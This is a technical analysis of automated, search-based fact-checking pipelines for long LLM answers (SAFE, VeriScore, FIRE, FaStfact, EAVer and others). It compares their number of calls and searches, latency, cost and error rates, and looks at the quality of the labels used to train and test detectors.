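VeriScore's claims are longer than FActScore's because some statements lose their meaning when split. For example, one claim says that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence for the win and for the reputation would not show that one led to the other. In samples of 200 claims each, VeriScore's claims from answers to general questions averaged 12 words, while FActScore's claims from biographies averaged 7.

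Researchers still use all three designs. *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps FActScore's two stages of extracting facts and validating them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adapts SAFE to legal and clinical questions, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. Cost already influences which design they choose. *FactAlign* (2024) follows SAFE's steps but saves money by searching Wikipedia, which covers less than Google.

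### How many calls and searches an answer needs

Rajendhran and colleagues counted what VeriScore does with a typical answer of 14 sentences, which yields 23 claims:

- 14 calls to extract claims, one per sentence
- 23 Google searches, one per claim
- 23 calls to judge the claims

That makes 60 calls in all. An answer with S sentences and C claims takes S + 2C calls. FActScore follows the same formula, but C is larger because it splits the text more finely and keeps every claim.

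SAFE needs far more calls. Zheng and colleagues count up to 13 for a single relevant claim: two for rewriting the claim and checking its relevance, ten for five rounds of writing a query and searching, and one for the verdict. Even a claim like "Longwood House is a place" can take 13 calls. If SAFE also makes one extraction call per sentence, an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims takes up to 14 + 13 × 23 = 313 calls.

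Zheng and colleagues also ran the pipelines on the same two sets of long answers and counted the searches. The table includes FIRE, a later method that searches only when its model isn't confident about a claim.

| Method | Searches per answer |
|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 |
| FIRE | 37.7 |
| FActScore | 35.9 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 |

All of these pipelines process each claim almost in isolation, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of claims. VeriScore would need 600 calls to check an answer with 140 sentences and 230 claims, which is ten times the typical length. The number of claims also depends on the model. In Min and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 facts, while those by Alpaca 7B, a small open model, averaged 17.

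The number of searches also depends on the type of text. Song and colleagues had GPT-4 answer prompts from several sources and counted the verifiable claims per sentence. They found 2.24 on LongFact, 0.92 on prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, and 0.03 in short stories. Benchmarks made of fact-seeking questions therefore overstate how many searches ordinary conversation would need.

Many of the searches are redundant. Claims in one answer tend to concern the same few people and events, so separate searches keep finding the same pages. On another set of answers, Zheng and colleagues found that 23.5% to 66.5% of the links that the older pipelines retrieved were repeats of links found for the same answer. Storing the results of past queries doesn't solve this, because queries that lead to the same page are usually worded differently.

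In an example from Rajendhran and colleagues, the evidence for a three-paragraph answer about Magna Carta includes at least seven snippets that date it to 15 June 1215, two of them identical. It also includes a snippet about a history of the 2001 attack on the Pentagon, which doesn't help check any of the claims.

### How long the check takes

Rajendhran and colleagues timed VeriScore on 200 answers. It took about 104 seconds per answer, with 21 spent retrieving evidence and 83 running the models.

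The answers in Rajendhran and colleagues' data average 300 to 370 tokens, and checking one with VeriScore takes around 25 times as long as writing it. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test of medical writing, GPT-4.1 produced 3,331 tokens in 39 seconds, including search time. At that speed, about 85 tokens per second, a model would write one of these answers in about 4 seconds.

SAFE is even slower. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, gave it 559 ready-made claims to check. With GPT-4o, this took 4.62 hours, or about 30 seconds per claim, so 23 claims would take over 11 minutes. Switching to the much smaller GPT-4o mini only reduced the total to 4.25 hours, because each claim still has to go through a long series of calls and searches.

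Most of the delay comes from doing these steps one after another. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) needed a faster VeriScore to reward a model for accuracy during training. They extracted claims from all the sentences at once, ran the searches simultaneously, and then judged all the claims at once. This reduced the average time from 2 minutes to less than 5 seconds.

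This result weakens the argument that search-based checking is too slow for finished answers. An answer of 300 to 370 tokens takes about a minute to read, so a warning after 5 seconds could still appear before the reader gets to most of the text.

SAFE would benefit less from running steps in parallel. It can check different claims simultaneously, but the five rounds for each claim must run in order because each new query depends on the earlier results. Even with unlimited computing power, checking an answer would take about as long as checking its slowest claim, which is half a minute or more at the speeds Xie and colleagues measured.

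Running calls in parallel doesn't reduce their number. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept a pool of servers ready, all running a 70-billion-parameter model, but each answer still needed every extraction call, search and verdict.

### Why the check can't keep up with the writing

A pipeline can't reliably extract a claim until the sentence is complete. For example, in "Einstein failed mathematics at school, according to a popular myth," the part before the comma is false, but the whole sentence is true. A detector that extracted claims from unfinished sentences would raise false alarms in such cases, and it would have to repeat the extraction as each sentence grew.

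VeriScore often can't start extracting claims from a sentence until the model has written the next one, because its prompts include up to one sentence after the current one. The version that Song and colleagues built with small fine-tuned models to save money reads the whole answer before extracting anything.

Waiting for one more sentence adds little delay. A model that writes 14 sentences in 4 seconds takes about 0.3 seconds for each. The check takes much longer. In Rajendhran and colleagues' measurements, a model call took 2.2 seconds on average and a search 0.9 seconds. Even if every sentence and claim has its own server, each claim has to go through extraction, search and judgment in that order, which takes about 5.4 seconds. In that time, a model writing 85 tokens per second produces around 460 tokens, more than the entire answer, so it would finish writing before the first sentence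 had been checked.

A system could hold back each sentence until it has been checked. If it checked the sentences in parallel, the reader would see the first one about six seconds late and the rest at the normal pace. This would keep the reader from seeing errors before they're flagged, but the model could still build on its own mistakes. If the first sentence of a biography gave the wrong profession, the model would have written a whole career to match before the system found the error. The system would then have to discard the text and start again. To avoid this, it could generate one sentence at a time and pause for several seconds after each, which would add over a minute for 14 sentences.

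This supports the narrower version of Obeso and colleagues' criticism, that such pipelines are unsuitable for detecting hallucinations during generation. Faster models and search engines would speed up checking, but it would have to become many times faster, and models that check faster will probably also write faster.

### What a check cost in 2023 and 2024

When researchers designed these pipelines, the alternative was to have people check the claims. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to break biographies into facts and check each fact against Wikipedia. This cost $4 per biography, or 10 to 16 minutes of work at those rates. They estimated that checking all 6,500 biographies in their larger comparison this way would have cost $26,000.

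Xie and colleagues independently measured the cost of checking 559 claims with SAFE, as shown in the table. The total excludes the cost of splitting answers into claims, because the claims came from existing datasets.

| Model | Model cost | Search cost | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 1.7 cents |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 0.6 cents |

ChatGPT's biographies contained 35 facts on average. At these rates, checking one biography with SAFE would cost about $0.58 using GPT-4o, which is 7 times cheaper than the freelancers, or $0.21 using GPT-4o mini, which is 19 times cheaper.

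VeriScore was more expensive at first, despite making fewer calls. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 answers with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or about $2.60 each. Some of the answers were long, and every call included detailed instructions with worked examples. Because of this cost, the researchers trained small open models to do the same job.

Xie and colleagues cite an estimate that checking a claim costs about 2 cents even with inexpensive services, which they consider "impractical for general users". At that price, checking an answer with 23 claims costs 46 cents.

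### What it costs at 2026 prices

The price of search varies more than tenfold between providers. Rajendhran and colleagues based their estimates on $0.75 per 1,000 queries from Serper, a service that returns Google's results as titles, links and snippets. Search services designed for AI systems charge more. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) lists $5 per 1,000 requests for Perplexity's cheapest tier, $14 to $35 for Google's Gemini and $10 to $30 for OpenAI. OpenAI also charges its usual input price for the roughly 8,000 tokens of web text that each search adds.

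We can roughly estimate how much text VeriScore's models process from what Song and colleagues paid. In mid-2024, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for GPT-4o and $10 for the version of GPT-4 they used. If the two models process about equal amounts of text, $2.60 pays for about 350,000 input tokens. This estimate may be too high for a typical answer of 14 sentences, because the answers in their experiments averaged 20 sentences even without the short stories.

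The next table assumes 23 searches and 350,000 input tokens per answer, at the autumn 2026 list prices used earlier for judges without search. It excludes output tokens, which add less than a cent per answer if the model doesn't reason before giving its verdicts. The last row includes the web text that OpenAI's search adds.

| Search | Model | One answer | 1,000 answers | A million answers a day |
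|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serper, $0.75 per 1,000 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.05 | $52 | $52,000 a day |
| Serper, $0.75 per 1,000 | GPT-6 Sol | $0.72 | $717 | $717,000 a day |
| Serper, $0.75 per 1,000 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.42 | $1,417 | $1.42 million a day |
| OpenAI, $10 per 1,000 | GPT-6 Sol | $1.30 | $1,298 | $1.30 million a day |

The cheapest option in the table may be good enough, because a model that is given the evidence needs less stored knowledge. Song and colleagues got good results from fine-tuned models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

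The other rows probably overstate what a careful operator would pay. In Rajendhran and colleagues' data, the evidence for a whole answer is about 4,400 tokens, so most of the 350,000 tokens are probably instructions and examples that VeriScore resends with each call. If 90% of the input qualified for Anthropic's discount on recently processed text, the model cost with Opus 5.5 would fall from $1.40 to about $0.20 per answer.

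When the model is cheap to run, search can make up most of the cost. With GPT-4o mini, search accounted for 87% of SAFE's cost. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which checks the results of people-search services against the web, reports the same share, $0.75 of the $0.86 spent on each query. SAFE's 107 searches per answer would cost $0.08 with Serper and $1.07 at OpenAI's lowest price, not counting model calls.

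### Evaluating a model and checking every answer

A company that wants to know how often its model makes false claims can afford any option in the table. Testing 1,000 answers costs between $52 and about $1,400, compared with $4,000 for human checkers at Min and colleagues' rate. The company can also use Anthropic's half-price rate for requests that can wait. Speed hardly matters for this kind of test, since at 104 seconds per answer, the checks take 29 hours one after another, or about an hour if 30 run at a time.

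A chatbot service has to pay this for every answer. For a million answers a day, the cheapest check costs about $19 million a year. A large AI company could afford that, but the check would cost far more than the answers themselves. Writing a 300-token answer costs about 0.62 cents with Opus 5.5 and less than 0.02 cents with GPT-6 Luna. The cheapest check costs 5 cents, which is 8 times as much as the Opus answer and over 300 times as much as the Luna answer.

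If the service ran its own models, a million answers a day at 83 seconds of model time each would keep about 960 copies of the pipeline's models busy around the clock. Processing many requests together on each chip would reduce the number of chips needed, but not the number of model calls. The service would also send 23 million search queries a day, or 266 every second.

These figures would be somewhat lower for ordinary conversation. At 0.92 verifiable claims per sentence, a 14-sentence answer contains about 13 claims and needs 40 calls instead of 60. Even then, the check would cost far more than the answer.

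Checking every claim can be worth the cost when a single error is expensive. A legal brief with 230 claims, ten times as many as the typical answer, would cost about $0.50 to $14 to check at the prices in the table. Even $14 is less than the cost of a few minutes of a lawyer's time.

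## How often search-based verdicts are wrong

Many search-based verdicts are wrong, even though searching the web for every claim costs far more than writing the answer. Zheng and colleagues ran four search pipelines on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 400 human-annotated long answers. The pipelines accepted 47% to 66% of the unsupported claims. Mistakes arise at every step, from splitting the answer into claims to reading the evidence.

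### Claims that change meaning when split off

*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that said the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" without the condition, so it judged an unconditional forecast that the answer had not made.

SAFE also dropped a causal link between two facts. The answer used the word "making" to present one as the cause of the other, but none of SAFE's claims included that link. A pipeline that checks only the individual facts will approve an answer that gets both facts right but wrongly presents one as the cause of the other.

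Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 real user prompts. They judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete. About half of these lacked a condition, and most of the rest contained an ambiguous reference. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 claims per answer and missed 1.24 causal or time relations.

An incomplete claim can still get the right verdict. On a second set of answers, Liu and colleagues had people complete the incomplete claims, then ran the same search-based check on the original and completed versions. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the claims. Far fewer claims were rated as supported and many more as contradicted, so the missing context had mostly made the check too lenient. If both percentages applied to the same answers, completing the claims would change about 3% of SAFE's verdicts. This estimate is rough because the second set of answers was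 chosen for having many incomplete claims.

One remedy is to split fewer sentences. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) checks simple sentences whole and examines the parts separately only when a sentence has a complicated structure. The checking model sees the full sentence in both cases, so it doesn't lose the sentence's conditions. The paper reports better accuracy with all five models tested. But the final verdict applies to the whole sentence, so the reader learns less about where the error is.

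### Opinions, repetitions and omissions

Wan and colleagues found fault with 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from a 19-sentence answer about the theory of knowledge. One was "The implications are significant", which is an opinion. Another was an empty statement that a truth is necessarily true. SAFE's relevance check also removed the definition of *a priori* knowledge as knowledge independent of experience, although the answer was largely about that kind of knowledge.

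This 68% failure rate comes from a single answer, and the paper names both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the model that wrote it. Most of the published examples are repetitions, such as separate claims that *a priori* knowledge is justified "using reason" and "using logic". SAFE can judge a repeated claim correctly both times, so the 68% isn't the share of verdicts that were wrong. Repetition wastes searches and gives one fact extra weight in the answer's score, but it doesn't mislead a reader who wants to know which statements are false.

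Omissions matter more for detection, because the pipeline gives no verdict on claims it fails to extract. Wan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash look for claims that VeriScore had missed in a quarter of FaStFact-Bench. For every 100 claims that VeriScore extracted, Gemini found about 10 missing ones in DeepSeek-R1's answers and 19 in GPT-4o's. These counts are approximate because they rely on one model's judgments.

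### Too little evidence, and evidence misread

In their abstract, Wan and colleagues blame many bad verdicts on "one-line" search snippets. The snippets averaged 24 words, while the pages they came from averaged about 7,000.

VeriScore found insufficient evidence for the claim about 27% annual growth in the smartphone market, which counts as "unsupported". The claim is false, so a system with only two labels would have scored this verdict as a success. But VeriScore would have given the same verdict if the claim had been true, which would have been a false alarm.

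After reading the full page, the checker reached a better verdict, but partly for a bad reason. It rejected the claim because growth varied from year to year, although "27% annually" could refer to an average. The sales figures on the page imply average growth of about 37% a year, so the claim is false under either interpretation.

The page isn't reliable either. Its table gives smartphone sales of 1.34 billion for 2023, but a passage elsewhere on the page gives shipments of 43 billion for that year. A checker that retrieved only that passage would approve a number about 30 times too high.

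A search-based checker can reach the wrong verdict even when it finds good evidence. Zheng and colleagues describe a checker looking up whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so relevant pages mention both years and the checker can easily pick the wrong one. The checker they trained gave the right final verdict 67% of the time when it had medium confidence in a claim before searching, and 80% of the time when it had low confidence. They suggest that obscure names lead to narrow searches and clear evidence, while half-familiar facts lead to broad searches that don't settle the detail.

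The researchers also collected 794 cases in which the checker had found enough evidence and still gave a wrong verdict. In 405 cases it accepted a claim it should have rejected, and in the other 389 it rejected a claim it should have accepted. They balanced the two groups deliberately, so these numbers don't show which mistake is more common.

### What the searches buy

The table compares the four pipelines, all running on GPT-4.1, with GPT-4.1 judging the same FaStFact-Bench answers without search. The first column of figures is the false support rate. The other two are estimates, calculated from the published scores, for 100 claims of which 20 are unsupported.

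| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught, of 20 | Supported claims wrongly flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without search | 61% | 8 | 3 |
| SAFE | 66% | 7 | 9 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 10 | 19 |
| FIRE | 48% | 10 | 10 |
| FActScore | 47% | 11 | 16 |

SAFE made 107 searches per answer but accepted more unsupported claims than the same model did with no searches. The other pipelines caught two or three more of the 20 unsupported claims but raised at least three times as many false alarms. Uninformative snippets could explain many of these false alarms.

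The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pipelines. Most of FActScore's and FIRE's claims matched nothing in the benchmark and went unscored, and the human labels may favour judges that work from memory. But these problems would have to distort the results very heavily for 107 searches to be worthwhile.

### SAFE compared with crowd workers

*Long-form factuality in large language models*, the 2024 paper that introduced SAFE, judges it much more favourably. It compares SAFE's verdicts with those of crowd workers on about 16,000 claims. The two agreed on 72% of the claims, and in a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. The paper concludes that language models can outperform crowd workers at this task, at less than a twentieth of the cost.

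If either SAFE or the crowd was right in each disagreement, SAFE alone was wrong on about 7% of all claims and the crowd alone was wrong on about 21%. Because the sample included only 100 disagreements, the 7% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 9%.

This supports the defence that human labels also contain many errors, and that disagreement with them shouldn't automatically count against a pipeline. But 7% is a minimum for SAFE's error rate, because it leaves out every claim to which SAFE and the crowd gave the same wrong label, as could easily happen with a plausible falsehood.

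The estimates in the table imply that SAFE got about 22 of 100 claims wrong on FaStFact-Bench, 13 by accepting unsupported claims and 9 by flagging supported ones. Accepting every claim without checking would have produced only 20 errors. The two studies used different answers and different models, so their results don't contradict each other. A detector can be more accurate than crowd workers and still miss most of the errors a reader wants to find.

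### Errors in the labels used to train and test detectors

Researchers need labelled long answers to train and test cheaper detectors. Labelling by hand is slow, so they often use a search-based system instead, and its mistakes end up in the labels.

Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 pick out the entities in each answer, search the web and label each one. In one audit of the labels, a person who couldn't see them researched 50 entity spans and agreed with Claude on 84%. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%.

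A larger check used Wikipedia passages that a language model had rephrased as conversation, so that Claude couldn't recognise the text. A model then planted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes, in 100 of these samples. Claude found 729 of them, or 80.6%. It correctly labelled every altered span it examined, so the 175 errors it missed were all ones it never picked out for checking. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in unaltered text.

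Claude sometimes flagged text that wasn't in the answer. In one example, it flagged a $5 million investment by Accel Partners in Facebook, although the answer hadn't mentioned Accel Partners. Obeso and colleagues discard any label whose text doesn't appear exactly in the answer, which removes these labels but not incorrect labels on text that does appear there.

The false alarms make detectors hard to compare. Suppose Claude labels 1,000 entities, of which 800 are true and 200 are false, and errs at the rates found in the planted test. It labels all 200 false entities correctly but also marks 126 true ones as hallucinated, so 39% of its 326 "hallucinated" labels are wrong. If those mistakes are random, even a perfect detector can't separate the 126 mislabeled entities from the other true ones. Its measured AUROC would be (200 + 126 × 0.5) / 326, or about 0.81.

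Obeso and colleagues' best probe scored 0.89 on LongFact answers by the smaller Llama model. If Claude's false alarms were random and as frequent as in the planted test, the probe could score that high only if more than a third of the labelled entities were false. Otherwise, either Claude made fewer false alarms on these answers, or its false alarms followed a pattern that the probe had learned.

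The researchers instructed Claude to answer "Insufficient Information" when it couldn't confirm a specific or obscure detail, and they counted that label as a hallucination. A probe trained on these labels could learn to flag obscure details, and flagging true ones would raise its test score. Perplexity and semantic entropy weren't trained on the labels, so part of the probe's lead over them may come from reproducing Claude's labeling habits. The published results don't show how large that part is.

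Obeso and colleagues warn that the planted test may understate the error rate, because facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what models write on their own. But the rephrasing may have introduced a few real errors, in which case some of the "false alarms" were correct.

The researchers also relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a larger model. Their probes' AUROC rose by only about 0.01, so the results don't depend much on which of the two models labels the answers. But both models come from the same company and could make the same mistakes.

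Trained checkers can inherit errors in the same way. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model on the VeriFastScore data, whose labels come from VeriScore. Zheng and colleagues trained their checker on the same labels. They showed the labels to Claude Opus 4.8, had it write 1,447 demonstrations of how to reach them, and discarded any that reached a different verdict, so the demonstrations they kept support the wrong answer wherever the label was wrong.

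Those labels may not be stable. When Zheng and colleagues reran VeriScore on answers from this data, 55% of the claims originally labeled unsupported came out as supported. The new run used a different model and fresh searches, and matching the claims adds some error. Still, a method whose negative verdicts change this often is a poor standard for judging other detectors.

### Whether model rankings survive the errors

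Defenders can also point out that these pipelines are mainly meant to compare models, which doesn't require every verdict to be right. If the errors affect all models equally, averaging over thousands of claims can still rank the models correctly. *FactBench* (2025) reports that its search-based checker's judgments correlate with human evaluations more strongly than those of earlier methods.

Suppose a checker accepts a share b of false claims and wrongly flags a share a of true ones. If a share p of a model's claims is true, the share that the checker accepts is

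p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b)

This score increases with p as long as a and b add up to less than 1, so more accurate models score higher, but the differences between models shrink. With SAFE's estimated rates, b is 0.66 and a is about 0.12. A model whose claims are 90% true would score 85.8% and one whose claims are 80% true would score 83.6%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to about 2 points. A company can still measure a gap that small if it has enough test questions.

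The ranking can change if the less accurate model's errors are harder to catch, which could happen if it invents especially plausible details. If the checker accepts 80% of that model's false claims instead of 66%, the model scores 86.4% and overtakes the more accurate one.

Published factuality rankings conflict. *FactBench* reports that Llama 3.1 405B is about as factual as the 70B version or less so. Liu and colleagues applied their own checker to answers to 649 *FactBench* prompts and found that 78.8% of the 405B model's claims were supported, against 73.4% for the 70B model. Their evidence came from web pages collected partly while checking the 405B model's answers, which may have favored that model. But the 405B model also led by 73.2% to 69.7% on questions from Reddit, for which the pages were collected while checking human answers. The two studies used different sets of prompts and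 different evidence, so the checkers may not be the only cause of the conflict.

In another case, the checker may have changed partway through a ranking. Wan and colleagues rank Qwen2.5-7B above Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times larger, and attribute such gaps to the models' design and training. Liu and colleagues found the 72B model more accurate. In Wan and colleagues' results, checking the 72B model's answers cost less than a quarter as much per token as checking the 7B model's, which suggests that a cheaper model checked the 72B model's answers. If so, the two scores aren't comparable, because a ranking can be right despite a checker's errors only if the same checker is used for every model.

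## Ways to make search-based checking cheaper

VeriScore makes 37 model calls and 23 searches to check a typical 14-sentence answer, and much of that work is repeated. Later checkers remove some of this repetition, and the most efficient one needs about three searches per answer.

### One model call instead of 37

VeriFastScore, which Rajendhran and colleagues built to replace VeriScore, searches before it extracts claims. It uses each sentence of the answer as a search query and keeps up to ten results per sentence. The answer and all the snippets, about 186, then go into one prompt. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reads this prompt and lists every verifiable claim with a verdict. The typical answer therefore takes 14 searches and one model call.

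Making 14 searches instead of 23 cuts the search fee by 39%, from about 1.7 cents to 1.1 cents per answer. The time saved is harder to determine. The table compares the mean times with the speedups that Rajendhran and colleagues report.

| | Search | Models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore, seconds | 21.4 | 83.0 | 104.4 |
| VeriFastScore, seconds | 13.5 | 9.5 | 23.0 |
| Speedup implied by the means | 1.6 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
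| Speedup reported | 1.9 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

All three reported speedups are larger than those calculated from the means. The researchers probably calculated a speedup for each answer and then averaged them, though this is a guess. If one answer drops from 100 seconds to 10 and another from 100 to 50, the average speedup is 6-fold, but the total time falls only 3.3-fold. For anyone paying for computing time, the relevant figure is 4.5.

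VeriFastScore's scores for whole answers have a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, and its average scores for 12 models have a correlation of 0.94. That is good enough for comparing models, but it is weaker evidence that VeriFastScore can find particular errors. It reproduced both the claim and the verdict for only 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different verdict for 18%, and left out 15%. The scores for whole answers can still agree because mistakes in opposite directions cancel, which doesn't happen in a list of suspect claims.

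VeriFastScore is not always wrong when it disagrees with VeriScore, because VeriScore is often wrong itself. When Zheng and colleagues ran both on the human-labelled answers in FaStFact-Bench, VeriFastScore accepted 36% of the unsupported claims and VeriScore accepted 50%. Judging by the published scores, both raised about the same number of false alarms. VeriFastScore may benefit from receiving all the evidence at once, since a snippet found for one sentence can support or refute a claim in another.

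A more worrying weakness of VeriFastScore is that it misses claims. The paper's first author reviewed 401 claims from 21 answers and found that only 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong, but the checker had missed claims in 29% of the answers. In half of those answers, it had listed claims only from the last few sentences. A reader who sees no flags in the first three paragraphs would assume that they had passed the check.

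The single pass also needed special training. Given three worked examples instead, GPT-4o found no claims in about 29% of the answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's. Newer models may well do better without special training.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

FIRE, a method by Xie and colleagues, checks one claim at a time by prompting a model for either a verdict or a search query. If the model is confident from the start, it gives a verdict without any search. Otherwise, FIRE runs the query, adds the results to the prompt and repeats the step. After a fixed number of searches, the model must give a verdict.

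The table compares its cost with SAFE's on the same 559 claims.

| Checker | Model | Model cost | Search cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 4.62 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 1.31 |
| SAFE | GPT-4o mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.25 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.25 |

SAFE made five searches per claim, while FIRE made about one per claim with GPT-4o and one for every three claims with GPT-4o mini. Xie and colleagues paid roughly 0.1 cents per search.

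According to its abstract, FIRE performs slightly better than other checkers while cutting model costs 7.6-fold and search costs 16.5-fold. However, it performed slightly better with GPT-4o, while the savings are for GPT-4o mini, measured against the average of several older checkers. Compared with SAFE alone, FIRE cut model costs 3.1-fold and search costs 14.7-fold with GPT-4o mini, and 1.9-fold and 4.9-fold with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o mini, FIRE also accepted 41% of the false claims on one of the three test sets, while SAFE accepted 21%. On the other two sets, they were within two points of each other.

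It is also easy to make a checker cheaper than SAFE. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, FIRE made about twice as many searches per answer as VeriScore, at least partly because its setup there split answers into very small pieces.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests a variant that retrieves evidence once for every claim and again only if the model triggers another round. The model triggered a second round for 25% of the claims in one set and 31% in another. Accuracy rose from 38% to 48% on the first set and fell from 60% to 56% on the second, but with only 63 and 55 claims, neither change means much. Giving the model the correct evidence raised accuracy much more, to 87% and 71%, so searching again is of limited use if the search keeps missing the right page.

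FaStfact, by Wan and colleagues, applies the same idea to a whole answer. One model call reads a long stretch of text, up to the entire answer, lists the claims and labels those that the model can settle from memory. FaStfact searches for evidence only on the remaining claims. On GPT-4o's answers, the first call settled about 66% of the claims. At that rate, an answer with 23 claims needs one extraction call, eight searches and eight more verdicts, or 17 calls in place of VeriScore's 60. If a third of the claims need a search, ten times as many claims need ten times as many searches. Wan and colleagues' description of the cost as growing more slowly than the length of the answer therefore holds only for extraction.

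The headline token saving in the FaStfact paper is probably too large. The paper reports 5,615 tokens per answer for FaStfact, 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE, but its more detailed results for the four models that wrote the benchmark's answers average about 22,700 for FaStfact. Wang and colleagues ran FaStfact with GPT-4o mini and measured 22,800 tokens per answer, against 30,800 for VeriScore, a saving of about a quarter rather than three quarters. The cut in searches was much larger, from 33.6 per answer to 4.7.

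Wang and colleagues also found FaStfact less accurate than VeriScore, and they attribute its low cost to its reliance on the model's own knowledge. FaStfact's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, was 65% on the 2,468 sentences that both checkers judged. VeriScore's was 74%, and guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but neither checker was theirs.

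Looking up evidence in a stored collection also saves on search fees. *FactAlign* found that replacing Google with Wikipedia had little effect on SAFE's results. The counts per answer from the two versions had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims, but a weaker 0.82 for unsupported claims, which are the ones a detector needs to find.

### Sharing evidence between claims

EAVer, which Zheng and colleagues released in September 2026, combines the confidence test with shared searches. A single trained model carries out the whole check:

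1. It lists every claim in the answer. It marks its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and names the person or thing that the claim is mainly about.
2. It groups the claims by that name, so that Einstein's birthplace, nationality and Nobel Prize all go under "einstein".
3. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it gives the verdicts immediately.
4. If its confidence in any of them is medium or low, it runs one search for the whole group and writes a one-sentence note of the decisive names, dates and numbers.
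5. It judges every claim in that group against the evidence, including those it was already confident about, and moves on to the next group.

The note stays in the model's context, so the model can also use it when checking later groups. If the answer later discusses the Nobel Prize itself, the relevant date may already be in context.

The table compares the version built on Qwen3-8B with VeriFastScore, and with Claude Opus 4.8 judging from memory.

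| Checker | Searches per answer | False support, VeriFastScore data | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore data | False support, FaStFact-Bench | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 42.1 | 72.2 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.62 | 38.3 | 70.6 | 36.3 | 65.0 |
| EAVer | 3.14 | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.9 | 74.1 |

EAVer makes 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore and has a higher macro-F1 on both the VeriFastScore data and FaStFact-Bench, although it accepts more unsupported claims on the VeriFastScore data. The scores imply that, out of 100 claims in that data, 32 of them unsupported, EAVer catches 19 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 9 true ones, while VeriFastScore catches 20 and wrongly flags 14. Out of 100 claims in FaStFact-Bench, 20 of them unsupported, each catches about 13, but EAVer wrongly flags 10 true claims and VeriFastScore wrongly flags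 20.

Opus 4.8 does almost as well there without searching, so EAVer's searches and training let a small open model match or slightly outperform a much larger one. The choice of small model matters, though, since a version built on Llama 3.1 8B accepted 58.5% of the unsupported claims on FaStFact-Bench.

Zheng and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and tested it again on FaStFact-Bench.

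| Version | Searches per answer | Tokens per check | False support | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.10 | 2,474 | 35.9 | 74.1 |
| No grouping | 6.35 | 4,821 | 39.4 | 71.8 |
| No confidence test | 7.65 | 4,058 | 36.1 | 72.2 |
| No reuse of notes | 5.72 | 4,260 | 40.3 | 72.4 |

Even without the confidence test, EAVer needs about half as many searches as VeriFastScore. Most of the saving therefore comes from sharing evidence, which doesn't require trusting the model's memory. Sharing also seems to help accuracy, since false support rose by about four points when either grouping or the notes were removed.

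It is unclear how well this works on much longer text. EAVer's training examples contained at most 40 claims and eight searches each. A legal brief with 230 claims about dozens of cases would need many more groups or have to be checked in pieces.

### When the checker is confident and wrong

FIRE, FaStfact and EAVer can all accept a claim without searching if the checking model is confident that it is true. This is a reasonable way to save money on well-known facts, such as the boiling point of water, but it is risky for popular misconceptions that the writing and checking models both learned from similar training data. A web search could catch such an error, unlike resampling or a judge without search, but these checkers would skip the search.

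Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and the checker confidently accepts 15 of those 50. Even if search then catches the other 35, the false support rate can't fall below 30%.

FaStfact's results on biographies are consistent with this worry. Of the five kinds of text in FaStFact-Bench, biographies had the largest share of unsupported claims, about 38%. FaStfact's average factuality score for biographies was 0.68, compared with 0.52 from the human labels. Over the whole benchmark, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.79, because FaStfact rated the other kinds of text too low. However, misread evidence could also have inflated the biography scores.

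EAVer's results suggest that confident errors are not the main problem. Without the confidence test, it searched for every group, which should have caught some of these errors, yet false support stayed at 36%. There may have been few such errors, or the model may have kept its first verdict whatever the search returned. On another set of claims, 85% of its high-confidence verdicts were right, so it does make confident mistakes.

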